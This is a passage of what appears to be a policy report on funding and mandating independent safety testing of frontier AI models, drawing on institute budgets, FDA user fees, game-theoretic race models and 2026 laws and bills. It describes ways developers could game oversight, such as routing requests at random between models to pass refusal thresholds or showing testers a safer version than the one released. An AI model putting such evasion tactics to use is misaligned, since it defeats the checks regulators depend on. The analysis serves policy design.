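Subsidising only systems that score below 40 would reduce the waste, since their developers wouldn't pay full price. The total subsidy would fall from $337.5 million to $112.5 million. But a developer with a score of 50 could then gain by deliberately scoring just under 40, because it would lose about $2.5 million in sales and save $3.75 million in fees. Every developer scoring between 40 and 55 would have the same incentive, and it's easy to make a system look less safe than it is.

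Choosing which dangers to subsidise is harder to game. In the earlier example where customers cared only about data leaks, 76% of developers bought the leak test and none bought the pathogen test, so paying for the pathogen test would not displace any private purchases. Developers might still not take a free pathogen test, because customers don't reward the effort. The government could offer a discount on the leak test to developers that take both.

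IFP, an American think tank, divides the work in a similar way. Its proposed budget for the US testing center assigns few staff to general capability tests because industry already runs these well. IFP still sees some value in the center running them as an independent check.

Small developers are another good target for subsidies. For the developer with $500 million in revenue, b was 0.05, so no developer of that size would buy a $5 million test without a subsidy. A $3.75 million subsidy would lead half of them to buy it, without replacing any private spending. The subsidy is worthwhile only if their models are dangerous enough to need the test.

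Governments can also fund test methods, which developers tend to underfund because their rivals benefit too. The UK institute gives away many of its testing tools, including the widely used Inspect. Whatever a government funds, it should pay the tester rather than the developer and require publication, except of dangerous details.

### What governments spend now

The British and American institutes differ far more in funding than in formal powers.

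| | UK AI Security Institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million including a temporary loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Fewer than 200 |
| Tests | Over 30 models by April 2026 | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The UK funding and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the number of models comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The US staff figure, from The Next Web, is probably far too high to be useful. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for around 40 people with nothing left for computing. The test counts aren't directly comparable either, since one model can go through several evaluations.

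Neither institute appears to charge developers. Dividing their budgets by the number of tests wouldn't give a price per test, because both also do research and advise officials.

Britain is increasing its spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October, without saying what period it covers. Even so, the institute struggles to compete for staff. It pays staff below senior level at most £145,000 a year, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

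American estimates of what the US center needs are several times its budget:

- IFP puts the cost at $26 million a year for a limited version and $84 million for one that could do everything the government has asked of it.
- Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates $67 million to $155 million a year for an enlarged center, plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up.
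- Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks it needs close to $100 million, although his own bill provides $20 million, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

The first two come from groups that want the center to grow, but there is a technical reason to think a small budget produces poor evidence. The UK institute has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because models achieve more when testers spend more on computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

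The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical help with methods for assessing whether humans could lose control of AI systems. Like the €9.08 million tender described earlier, this contract supports the regulator's own judgement and doesn't subsidise tests that developers order.

### The arrangement with Scale AI

In February 2025, the US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried to extend testing without paying for all of it. It chose Scale AI, which mainly supplies training data to AI developers, as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that developers of any size would be able to have their models tested using tests the two organisations designed together, and then choose whether to share the results with government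 institutes around the world.

Scale AI argued that this would save governments from building their own costly testing facilities, but its announcement gave no price. Letting developers choose whether to share results would have let them hide failures, unless the government knew who had taken the test.

The first benchmark from the partnership, DualChem, came out 20 months later, in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models often answered questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

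The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. The result is a useful shared test, but there is no public evidence that small developers have used the testing service Scale advertised. The arrangement is therefore poor evidence that developers will use a testing service if governments leave it to a private partner.

### Political control of the budget

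Public funding frees a tester from relying on developers for money but makes it depend on politicians. The US center received $10 million in each of the three years to 2026, while the models it tests became far more capable. In April 2026, the administration hired a director and removed him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later.

The center has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the center had been ordered to stop. By November, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House had asked the center's officials to report to the White House informally, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The article notes that critics fear political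 interference with the findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the center more money.

This weakens the case for making a government institute the only tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will also make federal agencies less independent. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the testing, a federal clearinghouse accredit and assign them, and participating companies pay for it through fees.

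### User fees in US drug review

Charging developers would also answer the objection that taxpayers shouldn't pay for risks that companies create. The best-known precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has charged drug companies user fees since 1992. Companies had complained of slow reviews, and the fees paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet targets for how quickly it reached decisions.

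Each year, the FDA starts with a base amount of revenue set under the law, adjusts it for inflation, workload and other costs, and sets fees to raise that total. According to the Federal Register, 20% must come from fees for new applications and 80% from annual fees on approved drugs. In the 2026 financial year, a company paid $4,682,003 for an application with clinical data and $442,213 a year for each approved product covered by the programme.

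User fees now provide most of the FDA's budget for regulating drugs, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Aaron & Boyden on Reimagining FDA's Corporate Funding* (2026). For fiscal 2027, the application fee fell by 1.7% to $4,600,753, while the base revenue rose by almost 6% to about $1.5 billion (RAPS, *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). The fee can fall while the budget grows if the agency expects more applications.

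Reviews became much faster. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. The same report found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the law and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, a difference this small could easily be chance.

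Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee laws had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper bound for the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was 56,000 years of life. By these estimates, the public gained even if the extra speed caused all of those withdrawals.

Deadlines may have done some damage, however. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in the same year that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The estimate was imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the problem is rushed decisions, which could also happen at an agency that taxpayers fund entirely.

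### Whether fees cause capture

Critics worry about capture, meaning that the FDA comes to serve the companies it regulates. The fee formula removes the most direct incentive to approve drugs for revenue. A company pays for its application even if the FDA rejects the drug, and approving one more drug earns the agency little because the agency sets later fees to raise a fixed total. Companies also can't take a rejected drug to a more lenient American regulator.

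The subtler risk comes from renewing the fees, which Congress must do every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its performance targets with industry. Because the FDA gets most of its drug budget from these fees, it has a reason to agree to targets that companies like, such as faster reviews. Daniel Aaron and Grant Boyden set out ways to reform or abolish the fees, drawing partly on a workshop held in June 2026. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants developers to fund an AI regulator, calls the FDA's approach "proven". That description is fair for review speed, but whether the fees lead to regulatory capture is still disputed.

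### What carries over to AI

The FDA's split between application fees and annual fees is the most useful part of the model. Suppose a public tester needs $84 million a year, IFP's figure for a fully equipped US center, and tests 30 models. Test fees would raise 20% of this, or $560,000 per model, and annual fees would raise the other $67.2 million. If every large developer had to pay the annual fee, whether or not it submitted a model, the fee wouldn't affect its decision to submit, so only the $560,000 would count towards F. With b = 0.25 and no other costs, participation would be about 96%, higher than with the $3.75 million subsidy and at no cost to taxpayers.

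This depends on the annual fee being compulsory, as in the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. If developers could avoid the fee by leaving, the average cost of $2.8 million per test would count towards F, and participation would fall to about 78%. The FDA can collect its fees because companies can't sell a new drug without its approval, but the US center has no such power over AI models.

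User fees wouldn't solve the problem of dominant payers. If five developers split the $67.2 million equally, each would pay about $13.4 million a year. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes similar fees for AI, points out that an AI regulator would need much less money than the FDA, which oversees around 30,000 medical products. A smaller budget would make the fees more affordable, but each of the five developers would still pay a fifth of the total.

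Deadlines would work for AI testing only if the tester has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require a government test before release but let developers go ahead if the test ran late. Cutting the tester's budget would be enough to make that requirement meaningless. When the FDA misses a deadline, by contrast, the company still has to wait for a decision.

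Several current proposals would take money from industry while limiting its influence. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the regulator for American brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but only non-industry money would fund the work of deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". This split is sensible because a company gains more from a lenient standard than from a cheap tool, and writing standards costs much less than running tests.

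A legislature may cut its own contribution once developers start paying fees. US drug law guards against this by letting the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a minimum level. An AI law could use the same condition to protect public funding for work that developers shouldn't fund, such as setting standards.

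## Choosing between voluntary and mandatory testing: what the models predict

A subsidy lowers what a developer pays for a test, but the developer's decision also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If it waits three weeks for a tester, it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Economists study such decisions by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody could do better by changing only their own.

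### How the same rules can produce two outcomes

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a prize. Each can work safely, or skip precautions and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If only one skips precautions, it wins the race; otherwise, they have equal chances of winning.

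The table simplifies their model by ignoring the cost of precautions. The model measures winnings per unit of time, so the prize is worth $100 million to a developer working at the safe speed and $150 million to one working 1.5 times as fast. A safe developer competing against an unsafe one earns nothing.

| Risk of disaster | Each earns if both are safe | Unsafe developer earns against a safe one | Each earns if both are unsafe | Equilibrium |
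|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 million | $120 million | $60 million | Both unsafe |
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million | $37.5 million | Both unsafe |
| 80% | $50 million | $30 million | $15 million | Both safe, or both unsafe |

When the risk is 50%, skipping precautions pays whatever the rival does. Both developers skip them, although both would earn more if neither did.

When the risk is 80%, there are two equilibria, one in which both developers work safely and one in which both race. If its rival works safely, a developer earns $50 million by doing the same and $30 million by racing. If its rival races, it earns $15 million by racing too and nothing by working safely. Each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a regulator couldn't predict the outcome from the payoffs alone.

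### When a pact between rivals holds

Suppose two developers agree to submit every model to an independent test. Each earns $50 million per release if both keep the agreement. If only one skips the test, it earns $90 million by releasing first and the other earns $20 million. If both skip it, customers trust neither, and each earns $40 million.

For a single release, the only equilibrium is for both to skip. But developers release models repeatedly, so each can threaten to stop testing for good if the other skips once. Skipping then gains a developer $40 million now and costs it $10 million in every later period. If it values each period at δ times the one before, the later losses are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) million dollars today. The pact holds if the gain is no larger than the loss:

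40 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 0.8.

In general, δ must be at least the one-time gain divided by that gain plus the loss per period. Even then, skipping is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to skip has no reason to test.

δ depends on how long the rivalry will last as well as on how patient the developer is. Suppose a developer discounts each period by 5% and sees a 20% chance per period that one company will win the market for good. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the pact fails.

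A pact is also harder to sustain when cheating is hard to detect. If the rival takes two periods to notice a skipped test, the cheating developer gains $40 million twice before it loses anything, and δ must be at least √0.8, or about 0.89, for the pact to last. If the rival takes four periods, δ must be at least about 0.95. A tester that promptly publishes whether a test took place therefore makes a pact easier to sustain, even if it keeps the results confidential.

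*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about the speed of AI development. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall with its rival's. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

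The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with two thresholds. The lower one is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow down, and the higher one is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. Below the lower threshold, the firms race. Between the two, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. Above the higher threshold, slowing down is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

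Firms can also develop a model internally long before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this lag is short enough, because a long lag lets a firm that exceeds that pace build a large lead before its rival can respond.

This result depends on the disaster hurting the firms themselves. In the example with the $40 million gain, suppose the developers would still earn $50 million each if both skipped the test, because only outsiders suffer. Breaking the pact would then not reduce a developer's later earnings, so the pact would fail however patient the developers were. A pact that breaks down also endangers outsiders, because the punishment for breaking it is that everyone stops testing.

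Free-riding can undermine a pooled fund, and it also reduces voluntary testing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that companies check AI systems too little whenever they don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause, and stop checking if they bear none of it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. More than 300 people played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

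Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their rival had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they fell behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers had not planned to test the last two effects, so these findings need repeating, but they fit the idea that a pact depends heavily on each side seeing the other keep to it.

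### Pledges backed by penalties

Han and colleagues also let the two developers sign a safety pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both sign. If a developer then breaks it, its rival or an outside institution imposes a penalty that slows that developer down. A developer that refuses to sign can take risks without this penalty.

When skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, most refuse to sign a safety pledge and race ahead if the risk is below about 33%. At somewhat higher risks, most sign, comply and punish those that cheat. When the risk is very high, they work safely without a pledge. Compliance with the pledge depends on the penalty. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and then break the pledge.

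Han and colleagues compare voluntary pledges with penalising every unsafe developer, whether or not it signed one. Strong penalties for all also slow developers down when the risk is low, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They recommend pledges because a regulator may not know the level of risk in advance, and the option to refuse lets developers keep taking risks when doing so is worthwhile.

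However, their measure of what is best for society is the developers' combined winnings. With a 20% risk, two unsafe developers in the table earn $20 million more in total than two safe ones. If a disaster would also cost outsiders more than $100 million, the expected harm to them would outweigh that gain, but the developers would still refuse to sign. The argument for letting developers opt out is therefore much weaker when a disaster would harm outsiders.

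### When a developer obeys a testing law

When testing is mandatory, a developer that cares only about money complies if complying costs no more than the penalty times the chance of being caught. Suppose a test costs $10 million, including the cost of delay, and a developer that skips it has a 20% chance of being caught. The penalty must then be at least $50 million to make the developer comply. If there is also a 10% chance that the test will force a $30 million repair, complying costs $13 million on average, and the penalty must be at least $65 million.

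The penalty includes lost business as well as fines. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a company can either spend 100 million Indian rupees a year complying with data rules or risk a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, breaking the rules costs 525 million on average, more than five times the cost of complying. The company complies as long as that chance is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more here than the size of the fine.

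Under a mandatory testing law, anyone can see that a developer has released a model without a certificate. It is harder to discover that the developer gave the tester a safer version than the one customers use, or that it has been running an untested model internally. The law could therefore achieve almost complete formal participation while developers evade the parts that matter most.

The choice of test also affects whether a law can work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies a regulator that sets a test for providers who know more about their own models than the regulator does. It warns that providers can use randomisation to game requirements based on a model's worst result across several groups.

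For example, suppose a law requires a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests in both chemistry and biology. One model refuses 100% in chemistry and 60% in biology, and another does the reverse. Both fail, but a developer that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 80% in both subjects and passes. The regulator could prevent this by testing each model separately, or by setting a stricter rule that no mixture of failing models can meet.

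### Paying testers for what they catch

Governments that license private testers also have to give them a reason to do good work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies under a law that requires every company to have an auditor. Auditors can be thorough or careless, and the government can't tell which. Each company can see how thorough its auditor is before it decides whether to work safely.

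In the model's main example, a thorough auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one catches none. Suppose a thorough auditor loses $1 million on each company it audits, while a careless one breaks even.

A bounty for each unsafe company caught does not keep auditors thorough, because it pays them nothing for preventing violations. If being thorough costs an auditor $1 million, the bounty is $2 million, and the chance of catching an unsafe company is 60%, the auditor earns $1.2 million on average and makes a profit of $0.2 million. But companies that face a thorough auditor start to work safely, so the auditor has nobody to catch and loses $1 million. It then becomes careless, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

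Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor and taking the money back from those that miss a violation. If being thorough costs an auditor an extra $1 million per company and the payment is $1.2 million, a thorough auditor whose company works safely keeps a profit of $0.2 million. A careless auditor's company works unsafely, so that auditor loses the payment and earns nothing. In this example, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being thorough.

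This scheme doesn't make every auditor thorough. If companies are unsafe whatever their auditor does, even a thorough auditor will miss some violations and lose payments, so it may not cover its costs. A much larger payment would solve this but would also encourage strict auditing where the risks are low. The benefits are smaller with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a concern because so few companies build the most capable models.

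Bounties fail in the model because companies can tell how thorough an auditor is. If they couldn't, some would misjudge it and get caught, so auditors would keep earning bounties. The recommended scheme depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. Bova et al. suggest monitoring AI incidents, but a missed danger might not cause an incident for years. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat would reveal missed dangers sooner, at least for tests that a second tester can repeat.

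### How a weak rule can make systems less safe

A law can apply to the company that builds a general-purpose model, to the companies that adapt it for hospitals or banks, or to both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show why the choice matters. In their model, a general developer first invests in a system's safety and performance. A specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Each company's cost rises with the square of its contribution, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

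Suppose each point of safety adds $1 million in revenue, which the two companies split equally, and adding x points costs a company x²/100 million dollars. Without regulation, each adds 25 points, for a total of 50.

Suppose the law requires the specialist's product, which already scores 50, to score at least 45. The general developer can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to supply all 45 points. The general developer saves $6.25 million and loses only $2.5 million in revenue, while safety falls to 45 points.

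On these numbers, a floor below 37.5 has no effect, one between 37.5 and 50 lowers safety, and a moderately higher one raises it. Rules for both companies can work much better. If the general developer must reach 50 points and the specialist 100, safety doubles. Each company also earns $6.25 million more than without regulation, because it can rely on the other's investment. Without a law, neither company would invest that much, because each would gain by leaving more of the work to the other.

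*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such backfiring. In its model, one provider supplies AI to several firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents directly cost only the firms money, but the provider can charge them more for a safer AI model.

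The two models' predictions differ because they assume different responses from the downstream company. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated specialist adds 25 points however safe the general model is, so a rule that makes the specialist fill a gap gives the general developer a new chance to save money. In Tsoy's model, firms already fill the gap up to the level of safety they want. A required minimum below that level changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces any firm's investment.

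In Tsoy's model, a rule that applies only to the provider can shift safety work from firms to the provider without making the product safer. Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training in total, and the provider supplies 60. If an audit makes the provider supply 80, each firm cuts its own contribution from 40 to 20, and the total is still 100. The audit would raise safety only if it required the provider to supply more than 100 units.

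Competition leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because it can't charge for the full value of its work. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy for the provider, funded partly by taxes on the industry, could correct this. Stricter audits or fines could also raise safety, but they reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market.

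These results assume perfect enforcement and exclude catastrophic risks. The firms in Tsoy's model want safety because accidents cost them money, so we can learn little from it about dangers that mainly affect outsiders.

### Standards, delays and commitments

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers that each choose when to release a system. Waiting makes the system better and less harmful, but the first to release gets more than half the market. Each developer therefore wants to release just before the other, and both release too early. Adding more developers makes the race worse.

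In Qi's main example, the first developer to release gets 70% of the market. Developers release after 0.38 units of time, while the best time for society is 2.64. A tax equal to the harm a release causes delays release to 0.78. Binding safety commitments delay it to 2.40, but developers ignore commitments that nobody enforces. A minimum quality standard can delay it to 2.64.

The standard does best because the regulator in the model knows the right level of quality and can measure it. Real safety tests are much less precise. Qi acknowledges that a standard nobody can define clearly may only cause delay.

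Qi also argues that a compulsory waiting period makes released systems less safe. Developers must stop improving a system when they submit it for review, and Qi claims that they would submit it earlier by the full length of the wait. But this doesn't follow from the model's payoffs. The wait delays both developers' earnings equally and doesn't change the advantage of being first, so they would submit at the same point as before and release a system of the same quality later.

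The concern makes more sense when a developer must meet a fixed date, for example because a foreign rival that doesn't have to wait is about to launch. A three-week freeze would then take three weeks away from development. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the developer fix safety problems during the review and having the tester check the final version.

### Rewards and purchasing conditions

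*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) models companies that need a regulator's approval to release their systems, and assumes that safer systems cost more to build. If approval is the only reward, the model predicts that companies will spend just enough to reach the regulator's safety threshold. Companies that would earn less from a release than it costs to reach the threshold will stay out of the market.

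Bornstein and colleagues propose comparing approved systems in random pairs and giving a bonus, such as a tax credit, to the company with the safer system in each pair. In their simulations, this raises safety by about 20% and participation by about 15%. The regulator has to measure safety accurately, because if the test is noisy, the bonus will often go to the company with the less safe system. The bonus also rewards companies for being safer than their rivals, so it could make them less willing to share safety methods.

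The reward for testing can come from customers instead of the state. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that a certificate has little commercial value unless buyers, investors or regulators use it in their decisions. Relying on customers can again produce two equilibria. Suppose a test costs $5 million, and a developer earns $1 million in profit from each of ten large customers. The test is worth buying if at least five of them insist on a certificate. But a customer can't easily insist until several developers have one, so developers and customers may each wait for the other. A government that buys a lot of AI could end the wait by announcing in advance that it will require a certificate.

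Buyers may also get a certificate without getting more safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models sellers, business customers and a regulator. Sellers choose how easy their product is to audit and, separately, how much to do to prevent harm. A minimum requirement for buying the product covers only how easy it is to audit, so a seller with good records can meet it even if the product is dangerous. The model also includes independent audits and penalties, which depend on evidence of harm.

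Customers in this model can recover some of their losses from the seller, but less if switching to another seller is expensive. The model divides the share they can recover by one plus the switching cost. If they could otherwise recover 60% of a loss, a switching cost of 2 reduces that to 20%. Purchasing conditions should therefore work best before customers have built their business around one developer's system.

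Insurance can also make testing a condition of doing business. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could force developers into a shared safety scheme with the government's approval, especially if they pool their risks. With a single pool, developers could not choose a lenient insurer, but the largest members could dominate the pool.

### Comparing the four regimes

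The earlier score model, in which only developers above a cut-off submit, gives a rough comparison of these regimes. With a $5 million test and b = 0.25, 60% of developers submit voluntarily. Increasing the payoff from submitting, relative to refusing, by $3.75 million raises this to 90%. A subsidy, profit from customers who insist on a certificate, or a 25% chance of a $15 million fine for refusing could each provide that increase. The effect on participation is the same, but different people pay. These percentages don't account for rivals' reactions, which could push participation well above or below them.

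| Regime | Predicted participation | Who bears the cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 60%; a pact could raise this to 100% if cheating is quickly visible and costs developers later profits | Developers that submit | The least safe developers stay out, and one broken promise can end a pact |
| Subsidised | 90% with a subsidy of $3.75 million per test | Taxpayers pay three-quarters of the fee, and developers pay the rest | Most of the money goes to developers that would have paid anyway, and a subsidy for the fee does nothing about delay |
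| Conditional (needed for procurement or insurance) | 90% if a certificate brings in $3.75 million of extra profit; close to 60% if few customers or insurers insist | Developers, which may pass the cost on to customers | Developers meet the requirement on paper, and buyers ignore dangers to outsiders |
| Mandatory | 90% if the expected penalty is $3.75 million; 100% if it is at least $5 million | Developers pay for tests, and the public usually pays for enforcement | Regulators miss hidden violations, developers do only the minimum, or a weak rule for one company lets another do less |

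## Checking the predictions against the regimes that exist

These predictions can be only partly checked against the regimes of 2026, because the clearest mandate hasn't started and government testers keep many results private. No American or European law yet requires a developer to get an independent test of every major model and publish the findings. The table covers the main regimes and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress.

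| Regime | Who gets tested, and when | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who sees the result | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies, no schedule | Not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | None |
| US government agreements | Five developers, before release | The government runs the tests | Taxpayers | The government and the developer | None in law |
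| California's SB 813 | Nobody has to take part | Not specified, so in practice the developer | The developer may pay market rates, whatever the result | Not specified | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue, yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer may pay, whatever the result | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
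| European Code of Practice | Signatories' riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | Not specified | The European AI Office | None for not signing, but the AI Act's fines still apply |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Large developers yearly; the largest also at least every six months | The developer, which must use a licensed IVO for the six-monthly reports | The developer may pay for the yearly audit, whatever the result | The public gets a redacted audit; officials get the six-monthly reports directly | Up to $1 million a day for skipping the yearly audit |

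### What the voluntary schemes offer

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. None of the four covers payment or timing. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

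Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord probably changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to use independent evaluators.

Under the agreements with the US government, officials test developers' models, often in versions with weakened safeguards so that they can look for dangerous abilities. But a developer can withdraw at any time, The Next Web reports. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House also asked developers to submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". By the end of July, it had shared draft standards with developers but had not published them, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

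California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, gives the state until January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to publish what it found.

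A developer that hires an IVO gets only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Under an earlier version of the bill, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

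That presumption alone could have made a test worth buying. If a developer expected to pay $10 million in damages on average and the presumption halved this, a certificate would be worth $5 million, enough to cover a $5 million test even if no customer cared about it. Victims would have borne the cost, because they would have found it harder to win their cases. Under the final law, uptake will depend more on customers and insurers.

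Connecticut has kept more of the original idea. Its pilot scheme allows up to five approved IVOs, and companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Neither state's scheme yet provides useful data on how many developers will pay for a voluntary certificate.

### What the mandates cover

Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. From 2028, an outside auditor must check each year whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework.

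The auditor doesn't have to test any models. When a large developer releases a model, it must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it can report that it involved none. A developer could therefore probably pass every yearly audit without submitting a model to an independent test.

The Illinois law removes the crudest conflicts of interest over payment. The auditor's fee can't depend on its findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether business ties like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The main conflict remains because the developer still chooses the auditor and can rehire it each year. Even state officials receive a redacted report.

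Developers must also cover the state's costs of running the scheme. Each owes a "pro rata share", but the law doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue, computing or something else.

The fines are probably large enough to make developers buy a basic audit. A developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, so the state would easily notice a missing report, and the fine only has to exceed the cost of complying. The $1 million maximum for a first violation exceeds the cost of a level 1 audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $300,000 to $600,000, but not the cost of a level 2 audit, which they estimate at $1 million or more. The $3 million maximum for later violations gives developers a stronger reason to pay for the deeper level 2 audit, though the law doesn't clearly require one.

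European law has larger penalties but a weaker requirement for outside testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models, but they can do this themselves. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as a recommendation.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with two main exceptions: the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

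A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. But the fine is for breaking the Act, and declining an outside test doesn't necessarily break it.

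### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require a yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed IVO for a more demanding assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies are in this top tier.

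The IVO would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, while the yearly auditor would check only whether the company follows its own framework. It would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, leaving the developer less chance to soften the findings before officials see them. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the department licenses the first one with room for a client, so a shortage of testers could delay the whole scheme.

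An IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This resembles Bova et al.'s scheme of taking payments back from auditors that miss violations, but the threat of losing its licence may work less well here because the IVO also needs the developer's business.

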